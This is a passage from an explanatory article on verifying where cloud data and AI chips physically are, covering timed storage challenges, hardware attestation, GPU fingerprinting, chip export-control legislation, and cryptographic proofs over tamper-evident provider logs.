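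Most customers can't run any of these tests without the provider's help. They reach their files through an interface that checks permissions, picks a copy and sometimes decrypts it, and they can't install an enclave on the storage machine. *Combining Usability and Privacy Protection in Free-Access Public Cloud Storage Servers* (2016) reports that Dropbox decrypted files on its own servers before sending them, while Mega left decryption to the customer's device. Two files at the same distance could therefore arrive after different delays. Dang and colleagues leave frequently changing files to future work, so their test is better suited to archives than to data such as mailboxes.

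No major cloud provider appears to offer its customers timed storage challenges. Proofs of possession are easier to find, but they don't show which country the data is in. In *AI data residency is a checkbox compliance still demands evidence*, Akave advertises a storage service with such proofs. Research on them continues, for instance in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026).

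### Why no challenge can rule out another copy

Timed challenges can reveal that a provider has moved a file, but not that it has copied one. As with sampling, a provider that secretly keeps a second copy in Virginia can answer every challenge from the promised copy in London. An honest provider's server would read the same data in the same way, so the answers and their delays follow the same pattern. Whatever rule the verifier uses to decide,

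Pr(pass | copy in London only) = Pr(pass | copies in London and Virginia).

If an honest provider almost always passes the test, so does one that stores the file at the claimed site but keeps a secret copy elsewhere. Asking more questions or setting a stricter time limit doesn't help tell them apart, because it affects both equally. The tiny false acceptance rates that Dang and colleagues report are for a provider that no longer has enough of the file on its local drives, not for one with an extra copy.

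Copying a file requires reading all of it, which keeps a disk busy and could slow the provider's other answers. A verifier can't rely on that delay to detect copying, because the provider can copy the file between audits, or as it arrives, before the verifier has sent any challenges.

The later version of *GoAT* (2024) acknowledges the same limit in a footnote. Its method is enough to check compliance with laws that require a local copy, but checking compliance with laws that forbid sending data abroad would also require trusted hardware. If a verifier had challenged TikTok's servers in Singapore about the files they held, prompt and correct answers would have been no evidence about the databases in China.

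The limit matters less when a provider cheats to save money. Regular challenges force it to pay for enough local storage to rebuild the file, which removes most of the savings from moving the file somewhere cheaper. The provider could still save money by keeping the promised backups abroad, or by using one copy to answer challenges meant for two.

*Proof of Replication* (Benet, Dalrymple and Greco, 2017) addresses the second trick with a proof that each copy has its own dedicated storage. Filecoin, a decentralised storage network, uses proofs of this kind. They can show that at least two copies exist, but they can never rule out additional copies.

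Even an honest provider has more than one copy of a file. *Towards Trusted Location Specific Information for Cloud Servers* notes that data has replicas besides its primary location, and that processing creates further copies in memory and inside the processor. A promise to keep data only at the claimed site therefore has to specify which copies it covers.

### What encryption and deletion add

Encryption can make a secret copy much less harmful. If the hospital encrypts its archive before uploading it and keeps the only key, nobody who obtains the copy in Virginia can read it. Storage challenges still work on encrypted files, and Juels and Kaliski point out that an auditor can hold the keys needed to check a file without holding the key that decrypts it. A regulator could test a police archive this way without reading any of it.

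Encrypting files with a key that only the customer holds works well for backups, which nobody needs to open on the provider's machines. It works less well for email or shared documents, because the provider usually has to decrypt them to search or display them and could copy them then. If the provider holds the key, encryption protects the customer from a thief who steals a disk but not from the provider. Anyone who keeps an encrypted copy can also read it if the key leaks, even ten years later.

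A provider can show that it has a file by answering questions about it, but showing that it has deleted the file is harder. Failing to answer doesn't show that the file is gone, because a provider that still has it can pretend not to know the answers.

A verifier can do better with a single drive of known size. Juels and Kaliski mention earlier work by Golle, Jarecki and Mironov on proving that a provider has set aside a certain amount of storage. Similarly, a verifier could fill a 10 TB drive with 10 TB of random data, which nobody can compress, and challenge the provider to return it. If all the answers really come from that drive, it has no room left for the old file. But the provider may own many other drives that could hold the file.

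Destroying the encryption key makes every copy of an encrypted file unreadable at once, including copies nobody knows about. This is probably the most useful form of deletion for cloud customers, and it doesn't require a list of the provider's drives. It works only if no copy of the key survives. A key is typically 32 bytes long, and copying it leaves no more trace than copying the file, so the customer can be confident only if the key never left hardware the customer controls.

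## Hardware that certifies what runs and where

A customer who holds the only key to an encrypted archive has to give it to a machine before the provider can search or edit the contents. Hardware attestation lets the customer release the key only to a machine whose chip and software the customer accepts. But attestation doesn't show where the machine is, so a verifier has to check its location another way.

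### From a key in the chip to a signed statement

Attestation starts at the factory, where the maker puts a different secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from this number, and that key should never leave the chip. The maker issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.

When the machine starts, it computes the hash of each program before running it. A protected register in the chip combines these hashes:

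new value = H(old value ‖ H(program)).

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The register begins at a fixed value, and software can add to it but can't overwrite it. Suppose an intruder has altered the second of five programs. The machine hashes the altered program before running it, so the register has already changed by the time the program could interfere. Only a restart clears the register, and then the machine measures the altered program again. (The chain has to begin somewhere, so the maker builds a small program into the hardware to take the first measurement.)

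The verifier then sends an unpredictable number. The chip signs it together with the register's value and details such as the version of the chip's internal software. Without this number, the provider could replay a statement signed last month, when the machine was still running the right programs.

Finally, the verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms that the maker hasn't withdrawn the certificate, and compares the register's value with the value the approved software should produce. To interpret a match, the verifier needs to know what the approved software does. If the source code is public and compiles to exactly the same file on any computer, the verifier can read the code and calculate the expected value independently. If the provider publishes only the expected value and keeps the software secret, a match proves that the machine is running that software,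 but the software might still copy files abroad.

### Keys for approved machines only

While a program works on decrypted data, an administrator of the machine may be able to read that data in memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts part of the memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so the provider's staff and the software that manages the machine can read only scrambled data there. Intel and AMD sell processors that can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and some Nvidia AI chips have a similar mode.

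Suppose a hospital has stored an encrypted archive and wants the provider to search it. The protected virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the statement that the chip signs. The hospital's key server checks the statement, encrypts the archive key with that public key and sends the encrypted key to the virtual machine. Only the software in protected memory has the private key that can decrypt it. If the signed statement left out the fingerprint, the provider could obtain a valid statement from one machine and have the archive key delivered to another.

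Neither storage challenges nor confidential computing can rule out a secret copy in Virginia. But the copy stays unreadable as long as no machine there can get the key and the approved software doesn't let the contents out. The hospital has to check both conditions. Search results, error messages and backups can all carry data out of the protected memory, so somebody has to read the code for such leaks. And if the key server checks only the chip model and software, a machine in Virginia with the same chip and software can get the key.

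Even checking the individual chip doesn't show where it is. If someone unplugged the hospital's server in London, flew it to Virginia and switched it on again, it would have the same key and programs and would produce equally valid statements. Satellite positioning wouldn't solve this, because the signals are too weak to pass through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's 2025 article about AI chips, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

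### Attaching a location to the chip

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a design in 2015 that adds a location tag to each server. When technicians install the server, they write the tag into protected memory in its trusted platform module, a small security chip. Each time the server starts, the module adds the tag to one of its registers, so the signed statement covers the tag as well as the software. A management program compares the tag with the customer's rules and blocks virtual machines from starting on or moving to a server with the wrong tag.

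This helps an honest provider, because it stops a mistaken setting from sending work from Frankfurt to Ohio. But a signed tag can still be false. A server tagged "London" keeps its tag when someone moves it, and the provider, who normally writes the tags in a commercial cloud, can write false ones.

A verifier can rely less on the provider by registering the chips during a visit. An inspector plugs a cable into each server, has its chip sign a fresh number, and records the public key. The customer's key server then accepts only chips on that list. The list shows only where the chips were on the day of the inspection, so the verifier still needs seals or repeat visits to find out whether any have moved. An interruption in service may be a clue, since a server can't answer requests while it is being moved, but the provider can attribute the interruption to maintenance.

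Timing the chip's replies allows more frequent checks of its location. If the chip has to sign an unpredictable number sent by a nearby landmark, no relay can answer in its place.

Signing can be too slow for a timed exchange, though. If a security chip needs a tenth of a second to sign, the delay adds 10,000 km to the radius of the circle. To avoid this, designers can have the chip use its signing key beforehand to agree on a temporary secret with the landmark. During the timed exchange, the chip then uses that secret to compute a short code very quickly. The temporary secret has to stay in protected hardware. Otherwise, the provider could copy it to a server beside the landmark and pass the test with the chip anywhere in the world.

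### A fingerprint instead of a maker's key

Many customers who rent GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, have no access to the maker's attestation. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026), Alpay and Alpay tested a substitute on five rented Nvidia GPUs. A customer can run it as an ordinary program.

A GPU contains many small processing units, and some have a shorter path than others to a given part of the memory. A program times how long each unit takes to fetch data from different parts. The table of delays serves as a fingerprint because it depends on the chip's physical layout. On one GPU that ran at full load for six hours, the typical variation in a unit's delay was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average.

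The fingerprints also matched all 358 processing units from two GPUs to the correct chip. But the GPUs were different products, with 170 and 188 units. The comparison didn't use those counts, but different products can be expected to have different layouts, which would make them easier to tell apart. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model can be distinguished. A customer would need to distinguish them to notice that the provider had moved a job to a GPU of the same model in another country.

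The method should be better at catching a provider that charges for one GPU model and supplies another. Nvidia's B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and fetching data across the join took 30 cycles longer than fetching it from the same side. The older V100 showed no such division.

To find the GPUs, Alpay and Alpay used ordinary delay measurements. Their first attempt was weak. They measured delays to 30 landmarks from a machine listed in Sofia, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, so they couldn't rule out Reykjavik. They did much better when RIPE Atlas probes around the world measured the delay to the rented machine:

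| | V100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks used | 167 | 168 |
| Reported distance from the declared site | Within 270 km | Within 44 km |
| Radius of the smallest circle | 298 km | 79 km |
| Decoy locations rejected | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

They discarded one more probe in the B200 test because its reply was impossibly fast for its listed position.

The smallest circle alone can't place the B200 within 44 km of its declared site. If 44 km is a strict limit, it must come from larger circles that overlap only part of the smallest one, so a cautious verifier might rely on the 79 km figure instead. The decoys were also fairly easy to reject if they resembled those in the Sofia test, which included Tokyo, New York and Reykjavik. Ruling out Tokyo doesn't help a customer who suspects that a machine is in the next country, and a circle with a 270 km radius crosses a border in much of Europe.

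Alpay and Alpay concede that a provider with physical control can cut the power, refuse to run the program or avoid the landmarks. They also concede that their method doesn't show whether the machine's internal software is intact, and that the maker's attestation is stronger where customers can use it. They present the method as a check on cooperative providers.

They also claim that the fingerprint solves the relay problem, because a proxy can't reproduce the delays inside the registered GPU. That seems too strong. In the B200 test, the landmarks timed an ordinary network reply, while the full fingerprint takes about 2.5 seconds to measure. A proxy near the landmarks could answer the timing test while a GPU thousands of kilometres away produced the fingerprint. The certificate contains hashes of both results, which show that nobody changed them later but not that they came from the same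 place. The fingerprint also isn't secret, so a provider that had recorded it might be able to replay it.

### Finding exported AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers get around this by buying them through companies in other countries. According to Transformer, the Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months.

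In one respect, finding chips is easier than checking data residency, because nobody can copy a chip. If a chip proves its identity from near Kuala Lumpur, it isn't in China. The location estimate can also be rough when the border is far away. Mainland China is about 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur at its nearest point, and a chip that replies to a server in the city within 15 ms must be within 1,500 km. Hanoi is harder, because the border is only about 130 km away and the reply would have to arrive within 1.3 ms.

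*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026) reviews methods that the US could introduce in about a year. It rates delay-based checks as highly effective and unintrusive. Researchers have already built a rough version for Nvidia's H100. The estimated cost is under $1 million for the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. These sums are very small compared with the $1 billion worth of chips that one smuggling route can carry.

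However, a chip can respond only once it is installed and connected to a network, and smugglers typically divert chips in transit. A chip that doesn't respond could be in a warehouse, broken or smuggled to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry of each chip's location, which would at least show which chips should be responding. The check will have little effect unless owners have to explain why a chip isn't responding.

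Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a smuggler could use a private cable to make a chip seem to be elsewhere, or take over a landmark. The cable fools only estimates based on typical delays, not the strict limit. Taking over a landmark is more serious, because the smuggler can then make it report any delay.

For these reasons, they suggest using delay checks as a first warning and following up with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Inspections can fail too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working copies, bearing the maker's labels and serial numbers, of servers that had already gone to China. A serial number on a sticker is easy to fake. Avellar and Grunewald consider it stronger evidence if a chip is powered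 on and proves its identity cryptographically.

Another proposal is to use random return requests. The Commerce Department's export control agency would pick serial numbers from the registry, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If 5% of a large shipment were missing, a request for 50 random chips would have about a 92% chance of including a missing one. Owners would dislike the interruption, but data centres already replace faulty chips. One US computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia GPUs a year, so a small programme probably wouldn't add much work.

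In December 2025, on its own initiative, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but Nvidia wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia is also developing a location check based on communication delays to its own servers, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Optional software may help an honest company find a missing server, but a smuggler won't install it.

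The industry has resisted making such checks compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who backs them, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this, and Foster said the company had put nothing in writing.

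A location check also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly place the chip in Malaysia. The same problem arose with TikTok, whose engineers could open European data from China.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to carry safeguards against smuggling. Its requirements have since loosened. The original bill gave the government 180 days to act, according to Transformer. An August 2025 version published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) allowed a year and required a mechanism "that permits location verification".

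The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 allows a wider choice of methods. It requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic on-site audits or delay-based checks would qualify, with the Commerce Department choosing between the options. The law could therefore take effect without requiring any chip to respond to a landmark. The committee's text doesn't contain the explicit requirement for location verification that Avellar and Grunewald quote.

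Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The Super Micro indictment supports this objection.

Congress's list of actions, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, records a committee vote of 42 to 0 on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote instead, but the official record should take precedence. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would cost about $12 million through 2031, provided that Congress approves the money.

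Supporters then sought to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. The final House text, which appeared on 8 December 2026, includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, likewise reported that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote as early as that week. They also quoted a former White House official who said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would address the rented GPU in Malaysia.

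Congress had not passed the Act by 9 December, so its wording could still change. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the text it released on 8 December as negotiated, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had released separate versions.

### Trusting the maker and whoever has the machine

The chip's maker could choose to deceive the verifier, or be ordered to by a government, by certifying a key held in ordinary software. That software could then sign any statement, and the verifier could not tell. Honest mistakes are probably a more common danger. Makers sometimes have to fix flaws in a chip's internal software, which is why the signed statement includes the version number.

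Trusting the chipmaker may be enough for a hospital that mainly worries about a careless provider. It helps less when a European police force is worried about American law, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies too. Some foreign buyers of AI chips have the same concern. Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure, and Nvidia has replied that they contain no "kill switches" or backdoors. Transformer points out that delay-based checks need neither, but customers may still dislike a chip that reports to a server run by its maker.

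The US government would have a different reason to be careful if Nvidia ran the landmarks. Nvidia would be responsible for finding evidence against its own customers, and it would have sold every diverted chip. An audit firm paid by the provider has a similar conflict of interest. The government could avoid the conflict by running some of the landmarks itself or having an independent firm do it.

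Physical access is a harder problem because the provider whose honesty is in doubt normally keeps the machine in its own building. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers extracted secrets from hardware of this kind, including attestation keys. Intel and AMD responded that their protections aren't designed to stop such physical attacks, so in practice the provider has to guard the machine. A customer can accept that if it trusts the provider as a company and only wants protection from individual administrators or network intruders, but not if the provider itself may be determined to deceive.

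An extracted key can also defeat a location check. The provider could copy the key to an ordinary server beside the landmark, answer every timed challenge from there and run the real chip in another country. The key would match the right chip in the registry, and the round-trip time would be genuine. The maker could withdraw the certificate once it learned of the theft. Until then, the verifier might notice only if the same key answered from two distant places at nearly the same time. Extraction is much less practical on a large scale because each chip has its own key. A provider hiding one server needs only one key, while a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would have to repeat the attack on every chip the verifier might challenge.

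## Proving facts about a log without showing it

Timing, storage challenges and hardware attestation test a machine at the moment of the check. To learn where a customer's data went last March, a verifier needs evidence from the provider's internal logs. The provider can use cryptography to prove certain facts about those logs without revealing them. It has to commit to the log as it writes each entry, because otherwise it could fabricate a favorable log when asked for a proof.

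### A tree of hashes

A provider could commit to its log by publishing one hash of the whole file, but a verifier would then need the whole file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The provider hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which is the root. For a log with entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with H as the hash function and ‖ joining two strings,

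root = H( H(H(*a*) ‖ H(*b*)) ‖ H(H(*c*) ‖ H(*d*)) ).

To prove that *c* is in the log, the provider shows *c*, H(*d*) and the hash of the pair *a* and *b*. The verifier hashes *c*, combines the result with the other two hashes and compares the outcome with the published root. A provider that had altered *c* would get a different root. The verifier sees only hashes of the other entries. (The provider should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, or a verifier could guess an entry and check the guess.)

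Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below, so a billion entries need about 30 levels. A membership proof contains one hash per level. With 32-byte hashes, the proof is about 960 bytes, plus the entry itself.

Suppose the provider publishes a root and the number of entries every hour, and independent witnesses, such as a regulator and a university, record both. In June a verifier picks random positions in the January log, and the provider has to open those entries and prove that they belong to the tree. Proofs for 3,200 entries total about 3 MB. By the sampling formula, that many checks would probably reveal a fault affecting 0.1% of the log.

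The hashing takes little computation. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes software for small devices that processes over 130,000 entries a second. At that rate, a billion entries would take a little over two hours.

A sample of opened log entries will probably miss a single forbidden copy of the data, and it may expose another customer's business. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid both problems by covering every entry without opening any.

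### Every destination in the permitted set

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here, the statement would be that every log entry covered by a published commitment has a destination on the permitted list.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VerfGraph*, use a technique called a lookup check, which would suit this statement. Give each site a number, say 1 for London, 2 for Cardiff and 7 for Virginia. Let *A*ᵢ be the destination in entry *i* and *B*ⱼ the *j*-th permitted site. The provider counts how often each permitted site appears in the log, calls that count *m*ⱼ, and keeps the counts secret. The proof then has to establish, for a random number β, that

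Σ 1/(β + *A*ᵢ) = Σ *m*ⱼ/(β + *B*ⱼ).

If a log has three copies to London and one to Cardiff, both sides equal 3/(β + 1) + 1/(β + 2). If one of the London copies went to Virginia instead, the left side contains 1/(β + 7). The right side has only fractions over β + 1 and β + 2, and no choice of counts makes the two sides agree except at a few unlucky values of β. The number of unlucky values is at most about the number of entries plus the number of permitted sites. VerfGraph draws β from roughly 3 × 10³⁸ values, so even with a billion entries the provider has almost no chance of getting away with it. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, so rounding can't hide a difference.)

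The provider must not know β while it can still change the log or the counts, so the software computes β from a hash of the provider's commitments. The proof shows that the equation holds between values the provider has committed to. The verifier needs only the commitments, the permitted list and the proof, and never sees the sums.

A customer might prefer a narrower statement about its own data. *zkSBOM* (2026), a paper on sharing lists of software components, uses zero-knowledge sets. A provider commits to a set and can then prove whether an item is in it without revealing the other items or how many there are. If the set contained every pair of customer and destination in the log, a hospital could ask for proof that the pair "this hospital, Virginia" is absent.

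### What the proofs cost

*Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to what a residency check would need. The researchers simulated four routers that recorded the source, destination and volume of network traffic. Each router published a hash of its records every five seconds. The network's operator combined the records into one log with a Merkle tree and proved in zero knowledge that the records matched the published hashes and that it had combined them correctly. Customers could query the combined log and get a proof with each answer. When the researchers altered records after a router published its hash, the operator could no longer produce a proof.

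VerfGraph answers questions about a private database of people and their connections, such as who is a friend of a friend. The two systems perform very differently:

| | An and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | 3,000 network records | 240,000 database rows |
| Time to produce a proof | 87 minutes to combine the records, 16 minutes to answer a question | 1.3 to 9.9 seconds per question |
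| Size of the proof | 256 bytes, plus 177 KB of public output when combining records | 532 to 759 KB |
| Time to check it | 3 milliseconds | 17 to 29 milliseconds |

An and colleagues used a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove that almost any ordinary program ran correctly. It is easy to program but very slow. Their system took 87 minutes for 3,000 records, most of it spent updating the Merkle tree. At that rate, a billion records would take about 55 years. They point out that a specialised prover can handle 600,000 hashes a second on a laptop, while their 3,000 records needed only about 35,000 hashes.

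Ma and colleagues instead wrote equations for each type of question. Their system, VerfGraph, took under 7 seconds to handle questions that took its predecessor, ZKGraph, up to 330. *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025), which introduced ZKGraph, reports that proving time grew in proportion to the number of rows. If the same is true of VerfGraph, one server could process a billion rows, in about 4,200 batches, in 1.5 to 11.5 hours. This is a rough estimate from a different kind of data, but comparing destinations with a list should be simpler than searching for friends of friends. A large cloud provider may log far more than a billion events a day, but it could spread the batches over many servers and might need to cover only the events that create or move a copy.

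The proof software can also have bugs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) warns about compilers, which translate the code people read into instructions for the virtual machine. If the compiler makes a mistake, the provider can end up with a valid proof about a program nobody agreed to. The virtual machine can also be faulty. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) cites a flaw in versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 of RISC Zero, which the developers fixed in version 2.1.0. An and colleagues ran their experiment on version 3.0. A verifier therefore has to know which version produced a proof, and may have to distrust old proofs when someone finds a flaw.

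### Running the check inside an enclave

The provider could instead run an ordinary checking program over the log inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor, and release only the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this for AI models, where the developer wants to keep its model secret and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them.

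The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's hardware attestation, then send the model and the test, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

For a residency check, the provider would load its log and the verifier would supply the checking program. The program should first recompute the Merkle root and compare it with the root the witnesses recorded. Otherwise, the provider could load a log fabricated to pass the check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes a similar step, in which the verifier compares the hash of the evaluated application with the original file held by the funding agency. Both sides should also read the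 checking program beforehand, since a malicious one could leak log entries by hiding them in its output.

In the demonstration, which used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. An ordinary machine with the same number of processor cores cost $2.61, so the enclave was about 2.2 times as expensive. A graphics chip cost only $0.12, but that matters little here because hashing a log and comparing destinations doesn't need one. Even at 2.2 times the cost, an enclave check of a billion entries would still take only hours, and it would need much simpler software than a zero-knowledge proof.

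Auditing a log inside a secure enclave requires trust in the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so everyone involved had to trust Amazon, which would not work for a customer who wants to check Amazon itself. They suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers so that each reader can choose which result to believe. But the secret data would then be in several enclaves, and a break-in at any one of them would leak it. A provider with physical access to the machine may also be able to extract its signing key and forge the audit result. A zero-knowledge proof has neither weakness because it relies on mathematics and software that anyone can inspect.

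Verdicts also leak information if a verifier can ask for enough of them. About 30 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one entry among a billion. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an enclave-based auditor for private files that lets the audited party limit how many questions the verifier may ask in a given period.

### False entries

All of these methods start from the log the provider committed to, so they don't establish that the log is accurate or complete. *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers for Resource-Constrained Environments* (El Khatabi, 2026) proposes committing to sensor readings once a day. It acknowledges that the scheme doesn't prove that the readings were true, that the device collecting them received them all, or that the device committed to everything it received.

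If a provider copies a file to Virginia but records the destination as London, the false entry goes into the tree like any other, and every later proof succeeds. The provider can also keep the log entries accurate and falsify the list that matches servers to countries. A verifier can test that list by timing replies from the servers on it, but checking where a file was copied requires a second record that the provider doesn't write.

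Such a record could come from a neighbouring network. *Verifiable Network-Performance Measurements* (2010) proposes that networks issue receipts for the traffic they hand to one another, so that a network's false report would conflict with its neighbours' receipts. The networks would need modest equipment at their boundaries, plus storage and bandwidth for the receipts. This could work for a provider that rents its connections, but not for a large cloud provider that copies data between its own data centres over its own cable, because no other network would have receipts for that traffic.

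Another option is to put an independent packet counter inside the data centre. In *TRUSTSKETCH* (Cheng, Apostolaki and colleagues, 2024), an enclave on a server and the server's network card each hash the packets they handle, using a shared secret key. If someone injects or removes packets between the two, the hashes differ. This reduced the server's throughput by 7% and added 6 microseconds of delay, which seems acceptable. However, *TRUSTSKETCH* assumes the provider is trustworthy and is designed to catch a customer who has broken into the server, while a residency check has to catch the provider. The verifier would need a counter that the provider can't reprogram. *Network Traffic Hashing* (Amodo) explores one such counter, an outside device that hashes all of a computing cluster's traffic. Even then, counting encrypted packets sent to Virginia wouldn't show whose data they contained.

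### Missing entries

Leaving an entry out is easier than falsifying one, and it can happen by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied a system that decides whether an AI agent may take an action, such as issuing a refund, and records each decision in a hash chain. Each hash covers one entry and the previous hash. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk and then crashed it. Over five runs, the system lost seven decisions that it had already sent to clients, yet every chain still passed its check, because a chain remains valid when its newest entries are missing. A witness could detect the loss only if it had already recorded a hash that covered those entries.

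Shaw's remedy is to store the record safely before sending the decision. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks, the system handled 155,946 requests, and every decision that a client received was in the chain. Waiting for storage slows the system, however. On Shaw's laptop, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and the system could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer before delays grew too long. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each round trip to the database, the system could handle only about one a second.

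A cloud provider therefore couldn't wait for a distant witness to record each entry. It would have to send entries in batches, and a batch can disappear before it reaches the witness. Writing the record first also means that the log may list events that never happened. Shaw's chain held 287 decisions for requests that got no answer. In a storage log, a deletion entry might show only that the provider had approved the deletion.

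The system can also require proof that an action has been logged before allowing it. *Prezta* (2026), a design for controlling access to industrial equipment, suggests that users could be required to show that a request is already in a log before they get access. A storage system could likewise release a file for copying only after receiving a membership proof for the transfer. This would stop an engineer from copying a file without remembering to log it, but the provider could still bypass the check by reading the disk another way.

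Customer receipts help customers check whether the provider logged events they took part in. When a hospital uploads a file or approves a support engineer's visit, the provider signs a receipt promising to log the event. The hospital stores the receipt and later asks for a membership proof showing that the event is in the log. If the provider can't produce one, the signed receipt is evidence against it. This works only if customers store the receipts and check them, which many won't do.

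A customer may want to prove that a log omits an event without revealing the event. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) shows how to do this if the log's entries are in time order. Suppose the customer has a receipt for an event at 10:03, but entry 500 is from 10:01 and entry 501 is from 10:05. The event should be between those entries, but they are consecutive, so it is missing from the log. The customer can prove in zero knowledge that it has such a receipt and that two such entries exist, without disclosing any of the times.

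But the hospital gets no receipt when the provider copies its archive abroad overnight. A residency promise is supposed to rule out such copying, but it may happen entirely on the provider's own machines, where outsiders can't observe it. A proof that every destination in TikTok's transfer logs was permitted would have missed the databases in China unless the logs recorded the copying.

### Public certificate logs

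Hash trees with public roots have worked on a very large scale for years in Certificate Transparency. A website's certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real site. These files come from companies called certificate authorities, and a careless or hacked authority can issue one to an impostor. Certificate Transparency therefore puts certificates in public logs. A log's operator signs a promise to add a new certificate within a fixed time, and auditors can check later whether the certificate was added.

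The arrangement deals with missing entries unusually well because major browsers reject certificates that come without such promises, so an impostor's certificate is nearly useless if it is kept out of the logs. Website owners can also search the logs for certificates they never requested. Neither advantage applies to data residency, because an unlogged copy of a police file is just as readable as a logged one, and outsiders can't search a log that the provider keeps closed.

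The defence against showing different people different logs carries over much better. A provider could maintain two trees, one for the regulator and one for customers, and give valid proofs from both. To detect this, *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) has auditors compare the latest hash in the versions of a log they have each seen. With Merkle trees, a witness can also ask for a short proof that each new root extends the previous one, and sign the root only if it does. If verifiers accept a root only with signatures from three of four witnesses, at least two witnesses would have to sign both conflicting roots for the provider to get both accepted.

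Witnesses need very little computing power and never see the entries. It is harder to find organisations that are independent of the provider and will keep the service running for years. The witnesses' signatures show that everyone has the same log, but that log may still be incomplete.

### What cloud providers offer

Amazon's CloudTrail gives customers a log of activity in their accounts, with hashes for detecting later changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that this check relies on Amazon, which runs the service, and that this is a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute. CloudTrail protects a customer against an intruder or employee who edits the log, but it doesn't give customers access to Amazon's internal records of where it places copies of their data.

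No large cloud provider appears to publish roots of its internal placement logs or offer zero-knowledge proofs or enclave audits of them. Cost is probably only part of the reason. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) suggests a zero-knowledge proof that a machine's certificate comes from an approved cloud provider, without revealing details such as the machine's region. The main difficulty is likely to be persuading providers to publish the information the proof needs, according to the paper.

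Microsoft has come closest with Data Guardian, part of the European offering it announced in June 2025. According to Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, staff living in Europe will approve and monitor all remote access by Microsoft engineers to the systems that hold European customers' data, and a "tamper-evident ledger" will record that access. In a fuller description, Microsoft promises an entry for every access event across Azure, Microsoft 365 and its other commercial cloud services. An undated Microsoft product page lists the feature as "Coming soon".

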